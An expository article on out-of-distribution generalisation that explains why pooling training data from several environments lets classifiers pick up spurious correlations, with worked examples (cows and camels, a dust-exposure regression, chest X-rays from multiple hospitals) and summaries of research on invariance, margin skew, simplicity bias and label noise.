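# Out-of-distribution generalisation and the limits of pooling training data across environments

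## Predicting in an environment that supplied no training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means predicting well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. It is needed whenever a model is used somewhere that supplied none of its training data, such as a diagnostic model in a newly opened hospital or a wildlife classifier behind a newly installed camera. An environment, or domain, is a source or condition of data collection. Developers often have labelled data from several environments and usually merge it into one training set. Domain generalisation is the problem of learning from several labelled environments to predict in a new one that supplied no labelled data. Merging is the simplest method for this problem and the standard baseline.

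### Cows, camels and the same-distribution assumption

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the difficulty with a thought experiment. A developer trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs where most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. The link between cows and grass was real in the training pictures, but it depended on where the photographers took them. A relation between a feature and the label is a spurious correlation if it changes from one environment to another.

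In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for cows by the sea included water and beach and not cow. Their main experiment used camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras fixed in one spot in the wild. A classifier trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest had an error of 19.06% on images taken at those locations on other days and 41.04% on images from nine new locations. The species were the same and their overall proportions were similar, so a different mix of animals probably does not explain the higher error.

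Background explains only part of the difficulty with new locations. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% at the training locations and 19.56% at new ones, which is still more than twice as high. Lighting and camera position also differ between sites. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, also includes a jaguar that the model mistook for a cheetah even though it was attending to the animal. A drop in accuracy in a new environment is therefore evidence that something has shifted, but finding out what requires further tests.

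Large pretrained models make errors of this kind too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 types of spurious correlation behind mistakes that GPT-4o made on questions about images. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% of the benchmark correctly. Because the benchmark was built from one model's errors, this figure measures how hard these cases were for models of that date, not how often such cases occur.

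Standard supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a low error on held-out examples is good evidence of a low error later. The assumption fails when a classifier trained on photos of cows in pastures is given a photo of a cow on a beach, so its held-out error is no longer a reliable guide to its error on such photos.

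### Environment, risk and pooled training

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $e$ an environment with its own joint distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$. A predictor $f$ maps inputs to predictions, and a loss $\ell$ measures how bad one prediction is. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. Nobody knows the true distribution, so training works with the average loss on a sample, the empirical risk. Pooled training, or pooled ERM (empirical risk minimisation), merges the data of all $m$ training environments and chooses

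$$\hat f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n_1 + \dots + n_m} \sum_{e=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell\big(f(x_i^e), y_i^e\big),$$

where $n_e$ is the number of examples from environment $e$. A hospital with ten times the patients has ten times the weight. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, use a variant that first averages within each environment, so that small and large sources count equally; with equal sample sizes the two formulas agree. In both versions $f$ receives the input alone. The best it can do, even with unlimited data, is to predict well for the mixture of the training environments.

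### What shuffling discards

Machine learning developers often shuffle the merged examples before splitting them into a training and a test set, which makes the same-distribution assumption true by construction. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this shuffling does not happen in nature. It makes the two sets more alike but discards information about how the data change from one source to the next.

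MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, is an example of pooling data from different populations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had gathered handwriting from Census Bureau staff and, to test classifiers on a new population, from 500 high-school students in Maryland. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), an early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found the students' writing significantly harder than that of the Census employees. The makers of MNIST wanted training and test sets with similar distributions, so they put the digits of 250 students into the training set and those of the other 250 into the test set, then filled up both with digits by Census employees (Yadav and Bottou, *Cold Case*, 2019). The test set therefore measures how well a classifier reads new writers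 from populations already in its training data.

Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country have a green background, and 90% of those from a second country. If we keep the two sets separate, we can see that the link between cows and grass varies. Pooling equal numbers of pictures from each country gives 85%, a strong link with no sign of this variation. The shape of the animal, by contrast, should be related to the label in the same way in both countries. An invariant predictor is built on features like shape, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered.

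The damage comes from losing the record of which environment each example came from, not from shuffling examples within an environment. That record can sometimes be recovered after the data has been shuffled, as when Yadav and Bottou traced the MNIST digits back to their writers. Keeping the record doesn't guarantee success, however. If the figure had been 85% in both countries, comparing them would have given no reason to distrust grass as a cue.

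### Lowest worst-case risk and lowest average risk

"Predicting well in new environments" can mean two different things. Arjovsky and colleagues ask for the predictor whose highest risk is as low as possible:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is much larger than the set of training environments. It contains every possible condition of data collection, observed or hypothetical, including environments in which someone has switched off the Sun.

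The older goal is an average. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, assume that the training environments and the test environment are independent draws from one distribution over environments. Call it $Q$. The aim is then

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}\, R^e(f).$$

The same models can rank in opposite order under the two goals. The invented accuracies below are for four hospitals, each equally likely to be the next one.

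| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 94% | 93% | 58% | 85% | 58% |
| Model B | 82% | 81% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 77% |

Model A performs better on average, and model B performs better in the worst case. The average also depends on $Q$. If hospitals like the fourth made up more than about 41% of the population, with the other three sharing the rest equally, model B would perform better on both measures.

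In published results too, the better method depends on how the test environments are weighted. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) reports accuracies on Colored MNIST, a digit dataset in which the link between colour and label differs between environments. Pooled ERM scored 96.1%, 59.2% and 28.3% in three test environments. GroupDRO, a method that gives more weight to environments with larger errors, scored 54.1%, 64.5% and 75.5%. With equal weights, GroupDRO has the higher average, 64.7% against 61.2%. If the first environment has a weight of 60% and the others 20% each, pooled ERM leads by 75.2% to 60.5%.

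Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) present objections to both goals in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. A predictor with a good average may do badly in a large share of environments. The worst-case problem has no solution without restrictions on how environments may differ, because the training data cover only a few of them, and its solutions tend to sacrifice accuracy to guard against cases that hardly ever occur. Eastwood and colleagues propose a goal in between, which is to minimise the level of risk that the predictor stays under with probability $\alpha$ over the draw of a new environment. In the table, model A is better at $\alpha = 0.75$, since its error is at most 7% in three hospitals out of four, against 20% for model B. At $\alpha = 1$, model B is better again. Estimating such a quantile precisely takes many training environments.

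### How environments can differ

The joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ factors into $P(X)P(Y \mid X)$ or $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$, and distribution shifts are usually named for the factor that changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, a hospital may see a new mix of findings on its chest X-rays, while patients with any given finding have pneumonia as often as before.

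Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in the training data, but far more people have it. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain shadow appears in 80% of pneumonia cases and 2% of other patients. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has about a 4% chance of having pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, and about a 68% chance when it is 5%.

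Posterior drift occurs when $P(Y \mid X)$ differs between environments. Zhu and colleagues give the example of annotators who read the same sentence and disagree about whether it is offensive. If each annotator is treated as an environment, the same sentence can have different labels in different environments.

These categories overlap because label shift usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ as well, as with the shadow on the X-ray. Papers also define the terms differently. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) reserves the term posterior shift for cases where the distribution of inputs stays fixed. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) studies drift in which the label probabilities change but the best label for each input may stay the same. Whether the best label changes matters in practice. If 70% of one population and 90% of another call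 a sentence offensive, "offensive" is the best guess for both, but if the figures are 70% and 30%, no single answer is best for both.

The kind of shift in the cow example depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, the correct label for a given photograph is the same in every country, and only the mix of photographs changes. If the input is the background colour alone, the probability of "cow" differs from country to country. A network that relies on colour is therefore using a relation that changes between countries, even though the full image determines the label.

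If the training data contain no beach scenes, any probability of "cow" given a beach scene is consistent with their distribution, so the question of whether $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed has no definite answer for those inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) formalises this problem and addresses it by pairing inputs from the two environments, mostly near neighbours, and comparing the labels within each pair. The resulting measure stays well defined when the two environments share no inputs, but it depends on a choice of distance between inputs.

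### Domain generalisation and domain adaptation

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes unsupervised domain adaptation from domain generalisation by the data available during training. Unsupervised domain adaptation has unlabelled inputs from the test environment, while domain generalisation has no data from it. For example, a team that adapts a scanner model to one named hospital using that hospital's unlabelled scans is doing domain adaptation, while a team that ships one model to hospitals it cannot list in advance is doing domain generalisation. Zhu and colleagues distinguish the two by their target, which is the risk in one fixed environment for domain adaptation and the expected risk in a new, random environment for domain generalisation.

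*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places test-time adaptation between the two. In this approach, a trained model adjusts to unlabelled inputs once it is in use. Blanchard and colleagues' method also belongs there, since it processes the whole unlabelled test sample before classifying any part of it.

### Three lines of work

That feature goes back to the medical task that started the field. Flow cytometry measures physical and chemical properties of the individual cells in a blood sample. Before diagnosing leukaemia, a pathologist has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells by drawing boundaries by hand on a series of scatter plots. Laboratories keep the hand-sorted data of past patients. Each patient's cells follow a somewhat different distribution, but most cell types have known tendencies that hold across patients. In a 2011 conference paper, Blanchard and colleagues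 treated each patient as an environment and asked how to sort the next patient's cells automatically. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) addressed the cytometry problem with a method for finding a transformation of the inputs that makes the environments more alike.

A second line of work began in statistics with *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). Peters and colleagues noted that predictions from a causal model generally keep working when someone intervenes on the predictor variables, while other predictions may fail badly. They used stability across experimental settings to identify which variables are causes.

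Arjovsky and colleagues brought this idea to deep learning in 2019. Pixels are not variables in a causal graph, so the team proposed learning a representation and requiring it to be stable instead. A representation is the set of features a model computes from the raw input before its final prediction layer. A year later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that "learning from multiple environments" in the causal literature and "domain generalisation" in machine learning are names for the same problem.

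By then most experiments used images. Zhu and colleagues argue that this changed the problem. In the popular image collections, they say, one classifier can do well in every environment, so researchers stopped giving the predictor any information about its environment.

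## Why training on pooled data picks up unstable correlations

Pooled training may not find a classifier that does well in every environment, even when one exists. The usual explanation has three premises: a feature's relation to the label differs between environments, using that feature lowers the average loss on the merged data, and the next environment lies outside the range covered by the training data. If all three hold, minimising the pooled loss produces a predictor that uses the feature, and the predictor's error rises in the new environment. A small linear model can be used to calculate exactly how much each premise contributes to this result.

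### A regression with two inputs

Arjovsky and colleagues use an example with two numerical inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a numerical label $Y$:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y = X_1 + N, \quad N \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 = Y + M, \quad M \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, s)$ is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s$, and the noise terms $N$ and $M$ are independent of each other and of $X_1$. For example, $X_1$ might be a worker's exposure to dust, $Y$ the damage to the worker's lungs, and $X_2$ the reading of a device that measures the damage. The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$.

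Take a single environment first. A linear prediction $a_1 X_1 + a_2 X_2$ misses the label by

$$Y - a_1 X_1 - a_2 X_2 = (1 - a_1 - a_2)X_1 + (1 - a_2)N - a_2 M.$$

The terms on the right are independent, so the mean squared error is

$$s(1 - a_1 - a_2)^2 + s(1 - a_2)^2 + a_2^2.$$

Choosing $a_1 = 1 - a_2$ makes the first term zero. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives $a_2 = s/(s+1)$, so $a_1 = 1/(s+1)$. (Arjovsky and colleagues write these weights with $\sigma$, the usual symbol for a standard deviation, but the correct quantity is the variance.) The best weights $(a_1, a_2)$ are $(1/11, 10/11)$ when $s = 10$ and $(1/21, 20/21)$ when $s = 20$. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments, so $\hat Y = X_1$ is the invariant predictor.

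Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments averages the error formula over $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Because the formula is linear in $s$, the average is the same formula with $s = 15$, so the pooled weights are 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$. The table compares the pooled rule with the invariant one.

| Environment | Error of the pooled rule | Error of $\hat Y = X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $s = 10$ | 0.92 | 10 |
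| Training, $s = 20$ | 0.96 | 20 |
| New, $s = 100$, device unchanged | 1.27 | 100 |
| New, $s = 10$, $X_2 = 0$ | 18.8 | 10 |
| New, $s = 10$, $X_2 = -Y + M$ | 73.6 | 10 |

In the fourth row the device is switched off, and in the last its scale runs backwards.

### How much each premise matters

A relation can vary between environments even when the mechanism behind it stays the same. The device works the same way in both training environments, but the best weight on its reading moves from 0.909 to 0.952 because the spread of $Y$ changes. This variation does not cause the later failure. If both training environments had $s = 15$, pooling would give the same rule, with the same errors in the new environments.

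Adding the reading $X_2$ to $X_1$ lowers the pooled loss from 15 to 0.94, because the reading carries information about $N$ that $X_1$ lacks. More data from the same environments would only bring the estimated weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ closer to 1/16 and 15/16. Weighting the environments differently would not help either, since the weight on $X_2$ would stay between 10/11 and 20/21. If the noise in $Y$ has variance $b$ and the device's noise has variance $v$, the best weight on $X_2$ is $b/(b+v)$. This weight is zero when $b = 0$, that is, when exposure determines the damage exactly. The simple form of the argument therefore applies only where the stable features leave part of the label unexplained.

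The change that matters in a new environment is in how $X_2$ depends on $Y$, and it has to be large. An environment with $s = 100$ lies far outside the training range, but the pooled rule still does much better there than $X_1$ alone. At $s = 10$, the variance of the device's noise would have to rise from 1 to more than 11 before $X_1$ alone gave the lower error.

Under the worst-case goal, a new environment may set $X_2$ to any value, even a million, so any rule with a non-zero weight on $X_2$ has unlimited risk. For a developer who cares about average error, the better rule depends on how often the device fails. If the device is switched off in some future environments and the rest look like the first training environment, the invariant rule has the lower average error only when the device fails in more than about 51% of them. If the failing devices run backwards instead, the threshold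 is about 12.5%. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, reach the same conclusion more generally. They find that stability reduces average performance, and that how much stability is worth having depends on how much one fears large shifts.

### When the stable feature is enough

An animal's shape nearly always shows whether it is a cow, so $b$ is close to zero in the cow example. By the reasoning above, a classifier trained on merged photographs should gain little from using the grass. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) try to explain why classifiers use it anyway.

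They study tasks that should be easy. The stable feature, shape, predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in every environment. The background is independent of shape given the label, and it takes only two values in training. The classifier receives shape and background as separate inputs. Each condition rules out one of the more obvious causes of failure. Without the last one, for example, a classifier could fail because shape and background are mixed together in a single input.

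The analysis concerns linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs and predict "cow" if the sum is positive. When some weighted sum separates the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights, in Euclidean norm, for which the sum is at least 1 on every cow example and at most -1 on every other example.

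The max-margin classifier succeeds on the simplest such task. The shape score is $+1$ for every cow and $-1$ for every camel, and the background score is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. If the data include at least one cow on sand or camel on grass, however rare such pictures are, the smallest weights that classify every picture with a margin of at least 1 are 1 on shape and 0 on background. The failures on real images must therefore come from something this four-point dataset leaves out.

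### Hard examples in the larger group

Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate handwritten digits by their stable features grow with the number of training images. They do not prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare images whose shapes are hard to recognise. Cows on grass far outnumber cows on sand, so classifying the cows on grass by shape takes larger weights than classifying the cows on sand. The team calls this difference in weights a geometric skew.

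Suppose the least recognisable cow on grass has a shape score of 0.5, while every cow on sand has a score of 5. The camels mirror this, with low scores on sand and high ones on grass. Using shape alone, a classifier needs a weight of 2 to give every picture a score of at least 1. Weights of 0.4 on shape and 0.8 on background also achieve this with a smaller norm, about 0.9, and are the max-margin solution. This classifier labels every training picture correctly, but it gives a new cow on sand with a shape score of 0.5 a total of $0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.6$ and labels it a camel.

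Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $r$ be the norm needed to classify the minority group by stable features, divided by the norm needed for the whole dataset. Leaving out some small constants, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the spurious feature satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Changing the background then moves a score by at least 1.2, enough to push an example with a score of 1 to the wrong side of the decision boundary. As the two groups become equally demanding, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound falls to zero.

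The same geometry can cause failures that nobody would find by looking for a correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on cat and dog photographs, most tinted blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and species. When they tested it on photographs that were all tinted green, its accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more. They trace the drop to a relation, invisible to a person, between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

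*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes shortcut learning to the training objective. It studies another linear task in which the stable feature determines the label, and proves that the bias towards the max-margin solution makes the classifier depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. In the same task, a classifier that gives all examples an equal margin depends on the stable feature alone. Losses designed to encourage equal margins reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks without any annotation of the shortcut. So when the stable feature determines the label, pooled data may still contain enough information to avoid the shortcut with a better objective. In the dust example, any change of objective that reduced dependence on the shortcut would also raise the pooled loss.

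### Slow correction during training

Gradient descent reaches the max-margin solution only after unlimited training, and real training stops much earlier. In the four-point dataset, that solution ignores the background. Suppose the background matches the label in a share $p$ of the pictures. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so each pushes the weights towards its own features with about equal strength. The pushes on the shape weight all go in the same direction and average 1, while those on the background weight partly cancel and average $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, or 0.8 when $p = 0.9$. The classifier therefore gains a large background weight in its first steps.

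Later training steps reduce the background's contribution to the score relative to that of the stable features, but very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the losses do. For datasets without a geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving the ratio therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units. The ratio also contains a factor that is zero when $p = 0.5$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. They call this effect a statistical skew.

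To test this on neural networks, the researchers had to rule out the geometric effect. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that matched the label in the first copy and contradicted it in the second. Together, the copies formed a balanced dataset. To make an unbalanced one, the researchers repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so it cannot change the max-margin solution. Networks trained on the unbalanced dataset were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of objects and animals.

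Nagarajan and colleagues also show that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present, so the account is close to complete for this setting. They expect further causes of failure in deep networks and harder tasks.

### Simple features

One of those causes is that neural network training tends to produce simple functions. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A feature is very simple if one threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate along it in several bands.

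In one experiment, researchers joined pairs of images into one, with a handwritten 0 above a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck for the other. Either half was enough to predict the label. To find out which half the trained networks relied on, the researchers replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The networks did no better than chance with random digits, but their performance hardly changed with random vehicles, which showed that they had learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle.

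This happened even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In one synthetic dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, but the networks still relied only on the simple one. They could have reached a lower pooled loss by using a complex feature, so the premise that using the unstable feature lowers the loss fails here, yet training still picks it up. Averaging several networks did not fix this, and neither did adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to mislead it.

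How far this carries over to ordinary images is less certain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where features are easy to define. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. A bias towards simple features does no harm in a new environment if the simple feature is the stable one. But *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can still hurt some groups, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, when one group is harder for the model to learn than another.

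### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels can make a model even more likely to rely on a shortcut. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) analyse linear classifiers with far more weights than training examples. Such a classifier can memorise an example by using irrelevant details of the input, but this requires larger weights. Since gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest norm, they compare the norm of a classifier built on the stable feature with that of one built on the spurious feature.

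The trade-off is easiest to see by counting. Suppose that there are 1,000 examples and the spurious feature matches the true label in 99% of them. With correct labels, a classifier using the stable feature has nothing to memorise, and one using the spurious feature has 10 examples to memorise. Now flip a quarter of the labels at random. The first classifier has 250 examples to memorise and the second about 255, so the advantage of the stable feature has halved. In general the difference is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ examples, where $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ the share in which the spurious feature matches the true label, and $\eta$ the share of flipped labels. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious classifier has the smaller norm, with high probability, if

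$$\|w_{\text{stable}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C.$$

The left-hand side is what the classifier saves by using the spurious feature, not counting memorisation, and $C$ is the average cost of memorising one example. More label noise or a stronger spurious correlation makes the condition easier to meet, and more data makes it harder. A simulation with 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.99$ agreed with this. With correct labels, the classifier was almost perfect even on examples where the spurious feature was misleading. Its error on those examples rose steadily as Qiao and Low added noise, and fell again when they added data.

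Qiao and Low flip labels independently of the spurious feature, so the feature contains no information about the flips. The harm comes from having too few examples, and collecting more is a remedy. In the dust example, by contrast, the device measures $Y$ including its noise, so its reading helps to predict $Y$ however much data there is.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker on photographs. Qiao and Low used a version of Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. With 10% of the labels flipped, it fell from 81.5% to 64.6% under ERM. But it also fell by 12 to 18 percentage points under four other methods, including two that penalise differences between environments and had resisted label noise in synthetic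 tests. Mislabelling clearly lowers accuracy, but the drop alone does not show that greater reliance on the background caused it. Qiao and Low conjecture that ERM's failures from spurious correlations may be less pronounced in practice. Pretrained networks need few training steps, which leaves less time to memorise, and the spurious feature may not be the easier one to learn. For example, in a dataset of celebrity portraits, gender is the spurious cue for hair colour and may well be harder to recognise.

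### Can varied environments make the unstable feature useless?

Qiao and Low also suggest that data from more environments may help even ordinary ERM, because each environment has its own spurious correlations and learning all of them could become harder than learning the stable features. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) makes the stronger claim that large differences between the training environments bring pooled training close to an invariant predictor.

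Zheng and Teng's main example is nearly the same as the dust example, except that the variance $v$ of the noise in $X_2$ is adjustable. The weight on $X_2$ is again $b/(b+v)$, which shrinks as $v$ grows. Keeping $b = 1$, they compare a dataset of three environments, with $v$ equal to 1, 2 and 3, with one of thirty environments, with $v$ running from 1 to 30. Pooled regression came closer to the true model on the thirty environments. They describe the pooled weight as the average of the separate environments' weights, which is not exact. With equal amounts of data from each environment, it is $b/(b + \bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the average of $v$, so it drops from 1/3 with three environments to about 0.06 with thirty.

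Under the exact formula, thirty identical environments with $v = 15.5$ would give the same weight of 0.06. The feature therefore lost its influence because it was a poor predictor on average, and the differences between environments had no separate effect.

The same reasoning applies to Zheng and Teng's experiments on Colored MNIST, where a digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. When colour matched the label in 90% of examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, it matched in 85% of the merged data, and pooled training reached 28.3% accuracy in a new environment where colour was mostly misleading. When the second figure was 50%, colour matched the label in 70% of the merged data, and accuracy in the new environment rose to 49.5%. Two environments at 70% each would have given the same merged distribution. In a separate series, they moved the second environment away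 from the first in ten steps, and accuracy in the new environment rose from 28% to 56%, while accuracy in the first training environment fell from 84% to 73%.

An accuracy of 49.5% is no better than guessing between two classes. In the pooled data, colour predicts the label 70% of the time and shape 75%, so an ideal classifier trained on that data would follow shape whenever the two conflict and score 75% in every environment. The trained network fell far short, probably because it had not learned the shapes well enough from about 6,000 training images. A network trained on greyscale versions of the images reached only about 65%, so in practice shape was a weaker cue than colour.

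Zheng and Teng also offer two general theorems, but these add little support. In the proofs, they start with Fano's lemma, which gives a lower bound on the average error, but then treat it as an upper bound, so the conclusion doesn't follow. All their experiments use synthetic data, in which they could set the size of the shift.

Variation by itself does help when the unstable relation changes direction. Suppose half of the merged dust data came from environments where the device runs backwards, with the same mix of variances as before. The positive and negative relations between $X_2$ and $Y$ would cancel, and pooled linear regression would return exactly $\hat Y = X_1$. The regression's average training error would rise from 0.94 to 15, even though the device is accurate in every environment once its sign is corrected.

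## What happens to accuracy when more data sources are added

Adding a data source gives a model more examples and more varied conditions, but it can also create a correlation that neither the new source nor the existing data contained alone. Researchers have measured the effect directly by training one model on a single source and another on two, then comparing them on the same test data. Adding the second source improved accuracy in some settings and reduced it in others.

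### One hospital or two

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, made this comparison with four public chest X-ray collections from different hospitals, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. They trained networks on nine labels, one at a time, most of them single conditions such as pneumonia. For each label, they started with data from one hospital and added data from another, covering all 12 ordered pairs of hospitals, for a total of 108 settings.

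The test data in each setting came from both hospitals. Compton and colleagues divided it into four groups, the patients with and without the condition at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second hospital raised worst-group accuracy in 61 settings and lowered it in 47 (43%). When images from the second hospital instead replaced some from the first, keeping the training set at its original size, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings. Part of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore came from having more examples.

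The experiment shows that pooling can lower accuracy for some patients even in hospitals that supplied training data. The added images came from a hospital that was also in the test, so the conditions favoured pooling and the experiment does not measure domain generalisation.

### A correlation that neither hospital contains

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40% of patients at hospital A have a disease, but only 5% at hospital B. At both hospitals, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. Each hospital supplies half of the pooled data, and a model predicts the disease when it estimates its probability at above 50%.

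Within either hospital, knowing where an X-ray was taken does not help identify who is sick. In the merged data it is a strong clue, because a patient from hospital A is eight times as likely to have the disease as a patient from the other hospital. The table compares three models.

| Training data and cues used | Estimate for a patient with the shadow at A | The same at B | Accuracy on sick patients at B | Average accuracy at A and B |
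|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only, shadow | 73% | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| A and B, shadow | 54% | 54% | 80% | 80% |
| A and B, shadow and hospital | 73% | 17% | 0% | 87.5% |

The third model has the highest average accuracy but misses every sick patient at B. Its estimate of 17% is correct for B's current patients, but its accuracy can fall if the link between hospital and disease changes. If a new hospital has the same scanner as B but as many sick patients as A, the third model will classify everyone there as healthy and be right 60% of the time, while the other two will be right 80% of the time.

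The example also helps reconcile these results with earlier ones that favoured pooling. According to Compton and colleagues, a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues found that training on X-rays from two sources gave better average results on a test set drawn from both than training on either one alone. Zech and colleagues measured accuracy and AUC (the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one), neither of which shows how the worst group fared.

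### Did the networks use the hospital?

The real prevalences differed about as much as the invented ones. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, and edema (fluid in the lungs) in 26.0% and 1.2%. A network could also identify which of the four hospitals an image came from 73% of the time using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at its centre, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks trained only to detect disease picked up enough detail for a simple linear classifier to identify the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that were not in their training data.

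A network may contain this information without using it. To check whether networks used it, Compton and colleagues sorted the test patients by whether a guess based on the hospital alone would be right. In the invented example, the guess would be right for sick patients at A and healthy patients at B. In 37 of the 47 settings where pooling had hurt, accuracy rose for patients where the guess was right and fell where it was wrong. This would be expected if the network had started using the hospital to make its predictions. A network that had only become better at recognising the disease should not have lost accuracy on either group.

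For most conditions, the damage was greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. This fits the shortcut explanation, but rarity can also do harm without a shortcut. If hospital B in the example supplied four times as many images as A, only 12% of the pooled patients would be sick, and a patient with the shadow would have a 35% chance of disease. A model that ignored the hospital would miss every sick patient at both hospitals. Lowering the threshold for a positive prediction below 35% would fix this, but it would not stop a model from using the hospital as a shortcut.

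The effect also varied between diseases. Adding a hospital almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart but seldom improved detection of pneumonia, although the prevalence of both differed widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest this is because an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network has less to gain from recognising which hospital an image came from. Similarly, in the dust example, the device's reading was useful only because exposure did not explain all of the damage.

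### When balancing helps

The obvious remedy is to make the disease equally common at both hospitals. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower prevalence. This can remove most of that hospital's data. If hospital B has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are sick, raising its prevalence to 40% means keeping 750 healthy patients and discarding 8,750.

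Balancing did better than unbalanced pooling in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had hurt, but the balanced model beat the single-hospital model in only 33 of them. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had helped, probably because it removed useful data. Across all 108 settings, the balanced model did worse than the single-hospital model in 27%, or 16% when training set size was held fixed. For a given disease, balancing helped most when the two prevalences were far apart.

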